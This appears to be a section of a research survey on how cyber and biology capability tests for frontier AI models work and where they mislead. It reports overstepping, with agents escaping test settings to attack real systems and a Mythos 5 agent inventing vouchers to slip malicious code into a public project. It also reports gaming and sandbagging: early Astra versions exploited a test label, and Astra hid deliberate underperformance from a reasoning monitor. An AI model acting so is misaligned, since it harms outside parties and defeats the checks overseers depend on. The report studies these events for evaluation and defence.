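The result on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", is harder to attribute to luck. The range simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In April the model could not complete it, but AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show weakness against industrial systems, because the model had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer who had offered the April failure as evidence for an inability claim would have had to withdraw it, even though no new model had been released.

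Ranges take skilled people a long time to build. In May 2025 AISI's *Inspect Cyber* introduced a shared tool for building them, because teams were rewriting extensive set-up code for every new benchmark. By the later Mythos test, AISI still had only two ranges, too few to plot a trend. Ranges are also artificial, because their builders place every weakness on purpose, and AISI's have no defenders watching.

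### Current software and devices

At the top of the scale, the evaluator gives the model the same phone, database or browser that the public uses. Each challenge in Irregular's FrontierCyber sets a starting position and a goal, such as starting in an app and reading a protected file that the app has no permission to read. Only someone who reaches the goal can see a hidden value on the device, so marking is as automatic as in a CTF challenge. But nobody has planted a flaw or knows in advance whether the goal can be reached.

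If the model does get in, the evaluator has seen the dangerous ability directly. The flaw is in software that people are using, so the evaluator must next warn the manufacturer. Evaluators therefore need no proxy to test whether a model can find a flaw in a real system and use it to break in. No comparable test is possible in biology or nuclear work. Other parts of a cyberattack still need proxies, including the long work inside a defended network and the damage at the end.

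Irregular ran Sol and Astra on the same 226 challenges. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86. Irregular groups challenges by how hard it expects them to be. Astra solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges, compared with 14 percent for Sol; 30 percent of the Medium ones, compared with 15 percent; and 39 percent of the Hard ones, compared with 17 percent. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges.

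The total scores are more convincing than the difficulty labels. Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, and Sol's scores rose slightly from Easy to Hard, though scores should fall as difficulty rises. Because the challenges have no known solution, Irregular has to predict their difficulty from factors such as the programming language and how much scrutiny the code has had, and it says that individual predictions can be wrong. The zero on Elite therefore calls for caution too. There were only seven Elite challenges, and a model with a one in five chance of solving each would fail all seven about a fifth of the time.

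OpenAI's own experts got a different result on well-defended targets. They had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and could supervise it for safety but not suggest ideas. The model had web access and could run up to 64 helper agents at once. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours and the browser after 29, but the experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release.

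Irregular, which ran its tests without public internet access, reported no success against fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible because the targets, tools and budgets all differed. Anyone who saw only Irregular's result might have underestimated the model.

The browser episode also shows that "real software" is a matter of degree. One of Astra's successes in FrontierCyber was against a common browser with an important layer of protection switched off, and Irregular notes that a full attack would also have to get past that layer. Disabling a defence makes the target a proxy again, so the report on the test should list what was switched off.

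These tests are the most expensive of the four kinds. Irregular needs racks of phones and routers that it can reset to the same state before every run, and experts to interpret partly successful attempts. The tests are also hard to repeat, because manufacturers repair the flaws and published details may end up in the next model's training data. Irregular therefore compares models only when it runs them at about the same time on the same dated snapshot of the challenges. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10 percent, on an earlier snapshot and 15 percent on the later one, so comparing its old score with Astra's new one would exaggerate the difference between the two models.

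### What to pick, and how much time to allow

A successful attack on current software comes close to proving that a model can break in. A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because there may have been no way in. If the test uses a known flaw that somebody has already exploited, a solution certainly exists, so failure is evidence about the model's ability. Evaluators who want to show that a model is dangerous should therefore go straight to real targets. To show that a model is incapable, they also need solvable tasks that it hasn't read about.

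One way to get them is to keep the tasks private. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives contamination of public sets like Cybench as the reason the company writes its own. Privacy does nothing against saturation, however. SRE-Bench, a test of whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, has 262 tasks that its makers built from 19 privately written programs. Astra solved 88 percent of them at the first attempt and 99 percent within four. The test was new to OpenAI's system card and already nearly used up. (With only 19 programs behind the 262 tasks, it is also a smaller test than it looks.)

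The other way is to use flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, as OpenAI did. These flaws are realistic and new ones keep appearing, but the evaluator has to rebuild the set for each generation of models. A model trained this winter, for example, may well have been trained on reports of the flaws from June to August 2026. Access to the internet, or even to a project's public code, can also reveal the answers. In one of Irregular's challenges, Sol found that the programmers had fixed a security problem 55 minutes before the test began. It worked out what the fix was for and exploited the flaw in the version it was attacking, which did not yet have the fix. Sol finished five hours after the fix appeared, and the repaired version came out four days later. The run was no longer a valid test of unaided discovery, but it was an excellent demonstration of what an attacker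 could do in those four days.

Lee and Brumley limit each run to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They prefer this to a limit on time or money, which would penalise models whose providers are slow or expensive. In ExploitGym, a two-hour limit let some models take about eight times as many turns as others. This is a good argument for a turn limit when ranking models, but not when judging danger, because an attacker has no reason to stop at 300 turns. When OpenAI let Sol run into fewer limits on the rebuilt ExploitBench, its score rose from 5.5 to 11.5 percent.

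AISI faces the same conflict. It limits its short tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over several years, and says that this understates what they can do. It allows 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, and the best models were still improving when they reached that limit. A developer can reasonably publish results at both a fixed low limit and a higher one, but a claim that a model can't do something should rest on the higher one. Ideally, the evaluator would keep raising the limit until the score stops rising, and would report it if the money ran out first.

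Results also depend on the software and instructions around the model, and no single set-up is best for every model. Lee and Brumley sent models automatic reminders during a run, for example to submit what they had so far. GPT-5.5 reached the middle stages of an attack on 22 flaws with the reminders, up from 13 without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs broke off with technical errors. Using one set-up for both models would have underrated one of them. On FrontierCyber, Irregular tries several set-ups and reports the success rate for the best one, since a competent attacker would use that one too.

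## Checking cyber tests against live networks

When Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI added that its ranges were easier targets than real networks. A range score alone can't show how much easier, so evaluators also need evidence from ranges with defenders, from live networks and from real attacks.

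### What a range leaves out

AISI's ranges had planted weaknesses and no defenders, and the attacker started inside the network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the ranges also had no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. The networks were small as well, with about 20 machines in the range called The Last Ones.

The missing penalty for being detected may matter most, because an attack of many steps gives defenders many chances to notice it. Suppose that at each of 32 steps, defenders have a 5 percent chance of detecting and removing the intruder. An attacker who makes no technical mistakes would finish about 19 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent on a range without defenders. If the chance of detection at each step were 1 percent, the attacker would finish about 72 percent of the time. The result therefore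 depends heavily on the chance of detection, which the range doesn't measure.

There is some evidence that models are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. On Irregular's short private tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 percent on simulated network attacks and 85 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on both. The evasion score barely changed. The evidence is weak because the set of tasks is small, but it suggests that rising scores on simulated networks could exaggerate how much more dangerous the newer model is.

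The other gaps can make a range either easier or harder to attack than a live network. A planted route guarantees a way in, which a well-run company may not have. But a large organisation has old machines, forgotten accounts and staff who make mistakes, and an attacker needs only one opening. A simulated network of 20 machines has few of these weaknesses.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, to close some of these gaps. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's builders planted no route for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

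The company's network has separate corporate, management and research sections. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of its protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for signs of attack. Each model began on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for it. AISI told each model to take administrative control of the research section and gave it no other guidance.

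AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which made most of the headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent, which would still be very high for a network that experts had tried to secure. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

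Memory is unlikely to explain the results, since the range was new and the models had no internet access. Both Astra models ran experiments on the services they were attacking and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical. Under OpenAI's policy, a model can receive that rating by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

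However, a configuration mistake made the target less hardened than AISI had intended. The models had access to internal services from the start, so they could skip the planned first stage of the attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will test models separately from outside and inside the network. Until then, Zero Energy provides good evidence about what a model can do inside a network, but weak evidence about whether it can break in. This limitation matters less because real attackers often buy or steal their first access.

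AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well on its simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. The automatic protection software was running, but no person or AI agent responded to the attack. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Zero Energy therefore completely closed the gap created by planted routes and greatly narrowed the one created by weak defences, but it left the other gaps open.

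AISI ran the models without their cyber safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the results do not describe the public versions. This limits what the results show about OpenAI's ordinary customers, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the models have the ability.

AISI thinks the models could also do better with larger budgets, better supporting software or a human steering them, and it calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". It did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

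### Ranges with AI defenders

Employing a security team for every run would be expensive, and people get tired and learn the scenario. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, used AI agents as the defenders instead. They ran an AI attacker on simulated networks, first alone and then against agents that could repair weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond during the attack.

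Defenders greatly reduced the attacker's success. On two networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when it faced no defenders and none against the best defensive arrangement. In a military intelligence exercise, defenders cut the number of machines it took over from 16 to zero. In a company scenario, the attacker still got in, but it took over 45 percent fewer machines and advanced at a third of the speed.

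These figures probably overstate what an ordinary security team would achieve. In one arrangement, the defending agent had full control of every machine from the start. If it repaired the planted weakness before the attacker arrived, the attacker's score of zero means only that the exercise could no longer be solved. Runs on the platform with the 6- and 30-machine networks also lasted just 60 minutes, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15 hours on Zero Energy. Several of the researchers work for CYBER RANGES, the company that supplied the military and company scenarios, or for Alias Robotics, another firm in the field.

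In the company scenario, a small model acting as the defender spotted the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 had. It then made serious mistakes in its response, including locking itself out, and lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as were lost with no defender. Adding alarms to a range may therefore change very little if nobody competent is there to respond to them.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such ranges will stay useful as AI improves, because the defenders will improve along with the attackers. This helps with saturation, but it makes the score depend on the gap between attacker and defender. A model that fails against an excellent AI defender may still be able to ruin a hospital without one, so the failure can't support a claim that the model is incapable of attacks in general.

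Many organisations may be in the hospital's position. In September, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An evaluator would do better to report three scores, one with no defender, one with an ordinary defender and one with the best available.

### Authorised tests on real networks

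The most direct check is to let a model attack a real network with the owner's permission. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a team of AI agents that tested the security of a university network with 8,000 machines and did better than nine of the ten human participants. That network was hundreds of times larger than The Last Ones, so size and untidiness do not seem enough to stop AI agents. The result is weaker evidence about whether defenders would detect and stop a real attack, because defenders who know about a test may let it continue.

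Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its research platform, a near-duplicate that engineers use to try out changes. They found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because people directed the work, it shows that models are useful on real systems, but it doesn't show that they can attack such systems unaided.

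### Accidental attacks during tests

In the summer of 2026, evidence emerged from incidents that nobody would have approved as experiments. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the most awkward case for anyone who relies on a low test score. Paubox reports that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as responsible. OpenAI later said that Astra was not involved. Sol took part in this successful attack on a real technology company even though it solved only about 30 percent of ExploitGym, the benchmark the models were taking when they broke out, and failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

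The unreleased model may have done the decisive work, so this does not prove that Sol could have succeeded alone. It does illustrate a general weakness of tests that assign a target. The model must defeat one particular program or network, while an attacker can look for whatever is easiest. A model that fails the hardest cyber range might still be able to break into many ordinary organisations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. This is close to a natural experiment on how well cyber tests match live networks, because the models used the methods of a practice exercise on real targets and the methods worked. Anthropic also concluded that the models had discounted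 evidence that their surroundings were real.

In August, AISI disclosed an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two ranges, with internet access enabled and the developers' misuse filters turned off. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol.

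In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. AISI's ranges contain no wary people like the maintainer and don't test attempts to deceive people, so a range score would not have predicted the attempt or its chance of success.

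It is unclear what the agent thought it was doing. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the GitHub website was probably real, but it seems to have decided that the developers there were part of the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In some runs, AISI had mistakenly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the rules. These details matter a great deal for judging the model's intentions but less for judging its ability, since malicious code does the same damage whatever its author believes.

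The incidents show that skills from practice settings can work on real systems, but not how often they do. There are only a handful of cases, and they came to light because something went wrong and somebody noticed. An agent that quietly failed to break into a well-defended company would probably not appear in any report. The agents got in by basic means, which suggests the targets were weak, so the successes are weak evidence of what agents could do against banks or power grids.

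AISI's report is the most useful of these for estimating rates because it gives the total number of runs. Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 therefore strayed from its task in 21 percent of its 43 runs, compared with 3 percent for Sol. These rates depend on inclination as well as ability, so a model that never strays may be just as capable as one that does. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

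AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it was resuming most of the work, having tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The new controls make the tests somewhat less realistic, since a real attacker would have internet access. AISI had originally allowed it for that reason, while Zero Energy ran without internet access. An evaluator can restore some of the lost realism by copying tools and reference material into the closed environment, but a low score in such a test is more doubtful than before.

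### What criminals have done with AI

If range scores measure real danger, real attacks should eventually increase as scores rise. No such increase was visible for most of 2026. In September, Martin reported that software makers were releasing patches at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Officials were still saying much the same in early November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

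Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving AI agents. The attackers combined software made for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such tool was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

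The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. Attackers gained speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. This fits the agency's broader forecast in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

So far, the easier cyber tests match known misuse better than the harder ones do. Tests built on puzzles and old flaws in real programs represent fairly well what criminals are doing, but there is little public evidence of criminals using models for the kind of original research that Astra carried out on Zero Energy. This may be because few of them have a model that good. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on its cyber tests. If that gap holds, an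 open model as able as Mythos Preview could have arrived in the autumn.

The open models that AISI tested could not finish The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, the best of them, matched Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled. The NCSC didn't say which open models the attackers were using, and stronger ones have appeared since. But if models about as capable as those AISI tested are contributing to the rise in attacks, completing The Last Ones is far too high a threshold for concern about ordinary crime. It might still be a sensible threshold for attacks on critical infrastructure.

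Crime figures are a slow and incomplete check on cyber test scores. Victims may not know that an attacker used AI, and often have reasons not to report the attack. A lack of AI attacks can also mean criminals are earning enough by older methods, or that defenders fixed the flaws first. So a year with few known AI attacks doesn't prove that a high test score was a false alarm.

### How to tell that a cyber test is misleading

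A test exaggerates the danger if models that do well on it do badly on comparable live networks. The best check would give the same model the same tools, time and money in both settings, and would not tell the live network's security team when to expect the attack. A few trials would be enough to expose a gross exaggeration. If a model's true success rate were 90 percent in both settings, it would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding at most once in five live attacks. A smaller exaggeration would be much harder to detect, because a model with a live success rate of 60 percent would still succeed in at least four of five attacks about a third of the time.

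An easier way to detect an exaggerated score is to add an ordinary defender to the same range and see whether the score drops sharply. If it does, the evaluator should check whether the defender caught the attacker or only repaired the planted flaw. If the defender caught the attacker, the original score measured skill at attacking an undefended network.

A test understates the danger if a model fails it and then succeeds against the kind of target the test represents. One clear case refutes a claim that a model can't carry out such attacks, provided the model had little outside help. Sol's part in the Hugging Face break-in comes close to being such a case. Evaluators can also look for cases in crime reports, by checking which models attackers used and how those models scored before release. If models that scored below a developer's danger threshold are repeatedly used in serious attacks,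 the developer should lower the threshold or replace the test.

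## Writing biology tests without hazardous protocols

Cyber evaluators can have a model attack the same browser that the public uses. Nobody can run an equivalent test with a pathogen, so developers mostly test models on biology with written questions about harmless laboratory work. The people who write those questions cannot use three kinds of material.

Some material is published but too hazardous to put in a test. The facts may be scattered across decades of journals, and gathering them into questions with model answers would do part of an attacker's work. Other material is restricted, such as government records of past weapons programmes. The rest is tacit knowledge that scientists learned through laboratory work.

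Test writers avoid hazardous material by asking about related facts or safer organisms. They use what experts can infer from past cases in place of restricted records, and they ask working scientists to write down some of their unwritten knowledge.

### Questions about neighbouring knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), from 2024, tests knowledge closely related to the hazard. Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on topics such as the genetic engineering of viruses and the history of biological weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) links these questions mainly to the early stages of an attack, when someone is forming ideas and designs. Epoch AI compares many of them to quiz questions and suggests this is because the benchmark's creators wanted to help developers make models forget hazardous knowledge, which doesn't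 require a test of practical skill.

WMDP no longer separates models well. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a small open model for writing code, reports that Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss both scored 86 percent on WMDP's biology questions. On a harder test of virology troubleshooting, gpt-oss scored 41 percent and Llama 27 percent, though this gap is imprecise because it is based on 101 questions.

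The WMDP benchmark can still serve as a low-effort first screen for weak models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which lists WMDP among the company's preliminary tests. For a closer evaluation, G42 would compare a model's answers on weapons development with those of experts and, "more ambitiously", watch people do safe laboratory work with and without the model.

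### Finding the fault in an experiment

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can fix a faulty laboratory procedure. It belongs to LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse. The test writers took published protocols for ordinary experiments, introduced an error into each, described the bad result and asked how to fix the protocol. The original questions are multiple-choice. OpenAI rewrote 108 of them to require short written answers and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience. The company set its threshold for concern at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 54 percent.

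The change of format made a large difference. Epoch AI judged in June 2025 that models had largely saturated LAB-Bench, yet in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored only 41 percent on OpenAI's written version. Recognising the right correction in a list is easier than thinking of it. Marking may also explain some of the difference, because an AI grader compares each answer with an expected one and could reject a different correction that also works.

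Epoch AI criticizes ProtocolQA because errors invented for a test may not resemble the ones people make, and because a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. To stop models with web access from doing the same, Wallace and colleagues blocked some sites that publish protocols. This makes the test a better measure of reasoning, but less like the real threat. Looking up the protocol doesn't help much, though, when someone had the right one and carried it out badly.

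OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench around that kind of failure. It asked scientists with PhDs to write out protocols that they had used themselves and that were unavailable online. Anyone who started from a publication had to change at least several steps. The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52 after checking them. Each protocol has three questions about experiments that fail in a particular way because someone performed a step wrongly. Many of the errors are in work done by hand, such as breaking up a tissue sample.

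Twelve other scientists set the expert baseline by answering one question per protocol. The threshold is again the 80th percentile, here 36.4 percent. With twelve people, that is roughly the third-best score, and on 52 questions luck could move one person's score by about 13 points in either direction. The questions also cover only mistakes that their writers could describe. A beginner may not notice what went wrong, and the test leaves out tacit knowledge.

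The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is closer to the threat because every question concerns work with viruses. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, many of which include a photograph or other laboratory image. Each question ends with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and no others. When SecureBio had 36 virologists answer questions in their own specialities, with internet access, they averaged 22.1 percent.

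That figure understates the experts' ability. If a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80 percent of the time, the chance of getting all seven right is 0.8⁷, or 21 percent. A model that judged each statement correctly 92 percent of the time would score 56 percent. A model can therefore more than double the experts' score on the VCT by being only moderately more reliable on each statement. The strict marking does have the advantage that guessing earns almost nothing.

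The VCT also avoids the most sensitive organisms. McCaslin and colleagues offer sample wording for a developer's report that acknowledges a gap of this kind. The imaginary developer explains that expert advice on specialised laboratory techniques would be worrying because those techniques are a major barrier for novices. It then acknowledges that its virology test doesn't specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons.

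### Safer substitutes for dangerous organisms

Meta wanted to test knowledge of dangerous organisms without writing questions about them. It worked with the consultancy Frontier Design Group to ask outside experts which laboratory procedures an attacker would need to obtain, produce and process a dangerous agent. The experts then matched those procedures to "intentional proxies", Meta's term for agents with similar properties but less potential for harm. The resulting 300 multiple-choice questions cover practical knowledge and failed experiments.

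For a second test, the experts chose 15 low-risk organisms and wrote detailed protocols for acquiring each one and growing it in quantity. They added variants for different methods and conditions, which brought the total to 60. Meta used these protocols to make 400 questions in which a model must predict the next step, correct the order of steps or spot a missing one.

Meta's report gives no expert score for either test. It compares the coding model with three other open models, and all four scored between 44 and 51 percent on the protocol questions. This supports Meta's argument that releasing one more such model adds little risk, but it doesn't show whether a score of 44 percent is dangerous. On the practical questions, the coding model's score also depended on the format. It scored 70 percent when there was one right answer and 29 percent when there were several, so it would have been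 above a 50 percent threshold in one format and below it in the other.

Researchers disagree about whether a safer organism is a fair substitute. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, point out that models learn from published material, which differs from one organism to another. There is usually less public information on laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen than with a common harmless organism, but there may be far more on the pathogen's history as a weapon. A model could therefore do better or worse on the dangerous organism than on its substitute, and testing only the substitute would not show which.

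### Starting from the attack

The biothreat benchmark project, run by Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, works in the opposite direction from WMDP and starts from what an attacker would have to do. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue that a long list of unconnected questions can hide the danger. A model might fail three quarters of the list, yet the quarter it answers correctly could cover nearly everything needed for one crucial task.

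Ten biosecurity experts divided a bacterial attack into 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. The categories include choosing a target and avoiding the police, which purely biological tests ignore. Seven experts and eight people without biological training then wrote questions that an attacker might ask. The researchers included untrained writers because a small extremist group would ask cruder questions than a state laboratory. They cut the 2,991 questions to 1,361 by removing duplicates and any that were easy to answer without AI. They published the categories but restricted the ordered list of tasks, which could serve as a blueprint.

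*Biothreat Benchmark Generation* (2025) reports that the project had 1,010 prompts after further work on the wording. A prompt qualified only if it was hard to answer by ordinary web search, for instance because the search gave a wrong answer or would have taken hours. This replaces the expert baseline with an internet baseline, which suits a test of uplift, though in some cases the uplift may be only a few hours saved.

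Ackerman and colleagues tried the prompts on an unnamed open model. There is no answer key, so 15 experts rated the responses for accuracy, completeness and hazard, among other things. The responses averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy but only 4.8 for completeness. A multiple-choice test would have shown only that the model was usually right. At the lower of two thresholds, 88 percent of responses were accurate enough to cause concern, and 10 percent were accurate, complete and hazardous. At the higher threshold, the share that met all three criteria fell to 1 percent.

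The summary grades, a B+ and an A−, are less reliable than the ratings. They depend on how the researchers combined the three scores, and two sets of reported figures contradict each other. Under a looser rule, the overall share of responses that crossed the lower threshold is reported as 48 percent, but the shares reported for all nine categories are between 76 and 94 percent.

The project's more serious problem is the restricted material. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody known to have written such benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack. The experts reason from past cases, and a real attacker may be more inventive.

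OpenAI also built a test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that follows the stages of an attack. Models write long answers on five stages, from the first idea to release, and an AI grader marks them against detailed expert notes. The expert baseline is about 20 percent. An AI grader is much faster than 15 experts, but it gives higher marks to answers that resemble the notes. The notes can also be dangerous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people wrote plans with a model's help, and the designers had to make sure the marking scheme was not itself hazardous.

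Tests can resemble the threat more closely when the work is done entirely on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends tasks that match separate steps on a path to harm, with precise human baselines and as little hazardous information as possible. Its own tasks include DNA design and programming a laboratory robot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that every AI agent tested on these tasks beat the median expert.

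### Why developers use the tests, and what critics say

Epoch AI considers the VCT, a virology test, much more informative than textbook-style questions such as WMDP's. It covers practical knowledge relevant to creating animal viruses, and its writers tried to keep the answers off the internet. Epoch AI also ranks it well above LAB-Bench, which draws on published information about biology in general. But Epoch AI is still sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice scores, however hard the questions are.

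Epoch AI also criticizes developers' secrecy. Outsiders can read sample questions from the public tests, but for many private ones, developers publish too little for anyone to tell what the score means. For example, Anthropic reported a planning trial for Claude Opus 4 in which people with only the internet scored 25 percent. It would have counted a fivefold improvement as significant added risk, but didn't explain how anyone could score 125 percent. Some secrecy keeps dangerous details from attackers, but Epoch AI doubts that this accounts for all of it, because developers also leave out important details that would be unlikely to help an attacker. Readers have to take the results on trust, although developers may have an incentive to underreport the danger.

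Developers have sensible reasons for using these tests anyway. Software can run them on every new model within hours, and benchmark scores are the only results that outsiders can easily compare across companies and over time. OpenAI tests troubleshooting because it believes that laboratory skill is one of the main things a novice lacks. Harmless wording also helps avoid refusals. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss, it refused a substantial share of questions only on the test that asked openly about attacks.

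Epoch AI concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

### When the model finds the answer elsewhere

Test writers can check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on public questions with its scores on new, similar ones, or its scores with and without web access. Keeping questions private helps, as with TroubleshootingBench, but the test itself can also reveal the answers.

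OpenAI found such a leak in a protein design test by reading transcripts. The model saw five candidate proteins and had to work out which would bind to a target. Only one ever did, which the model wasn't supposed to know, but some early versions of Astra worked it out from a setting label in the test software that contained "single_true". The finished model scored zero. Picking one candidate at random should be right about a fifth of the time, so the zero probably reflects how the model chose to answer more than its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI is retiring the test.

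### When better models stop scoring higher

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to find questions that still separate models. This statistical method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is and how well it distinguishes between test-takers. Many tasks no longer separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real risks, so an average over all questions would understate the progress.

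Scores can also level off far below 100 percent. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4 percent on the VCT. Five months later, SecureBio measured Astra at 57.8 percent, the highest score it had seen. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, Astra scored 65.9 percent and the much weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5 percent. Astra's gains may lie mostly outside biology, or many of the remaining questions may have ambiguous or mistaken answers that would keep any model from doing much better. Having new experts check the questions that every strong model misses would help show which explanation is right.

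### When a refusal looks like inability

The released version of gpt-oss scored 0 on the long-answer test about attacks because it declined to answer. A copy that OpenAI trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology beat the expert baseline. Reading the zero as a lack of knowledge would therefore badly underestimate what people could get out of the model after downloading it.

Partial refusals are harder to spot. Astra scored 63 percent on OpenAI's 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, well below the threshold of 80 percent, but it had declined to fully answer about 16 of them. OpenAI prefers to count refusals as correct to get a cautious upper limit, which raises the score to 90 percent. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which would give 38 right out of 44, or 86 percent. Whether Astra crosses the threshold therefore depends on how the evaluator treats refusals.

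OpenAI's method of counting refusals as successes works badly on tests that models usually fail. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), models have to design a complete procedure for copying DNA, a routine and harmless laboratory job. Astra did best, passing 135 of 500 attempts and refusing none. Gemini 4 Argon passed 76 and refused 104, so counting its refusals as successes would raise its score to 180 and put it ahead of Astra. Leaving refusals out gives Argon a pass rate of 19 percent, against 27 percent for Astra, which is more plausible provided Argon didn't refuse the hardest tasks most often.

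Safeguards sometimes lower a model's scores without producing refusals that a tester could count. Anthropic released one model in June 2026 as both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic reports that where those safeguards apply, Fable scores about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8. An outsider who tested Fable on biology might see fluent, mediocre answers and conclude that the underlying model was mediocre.

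A model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning missed the deliberate failure in roughly nine cases out of ten. The same monitor caught Sol almost every time. Because OpenAI had ordered the deception, the experiment shows that Astra can deceive the monitor, but not whether it tends to.

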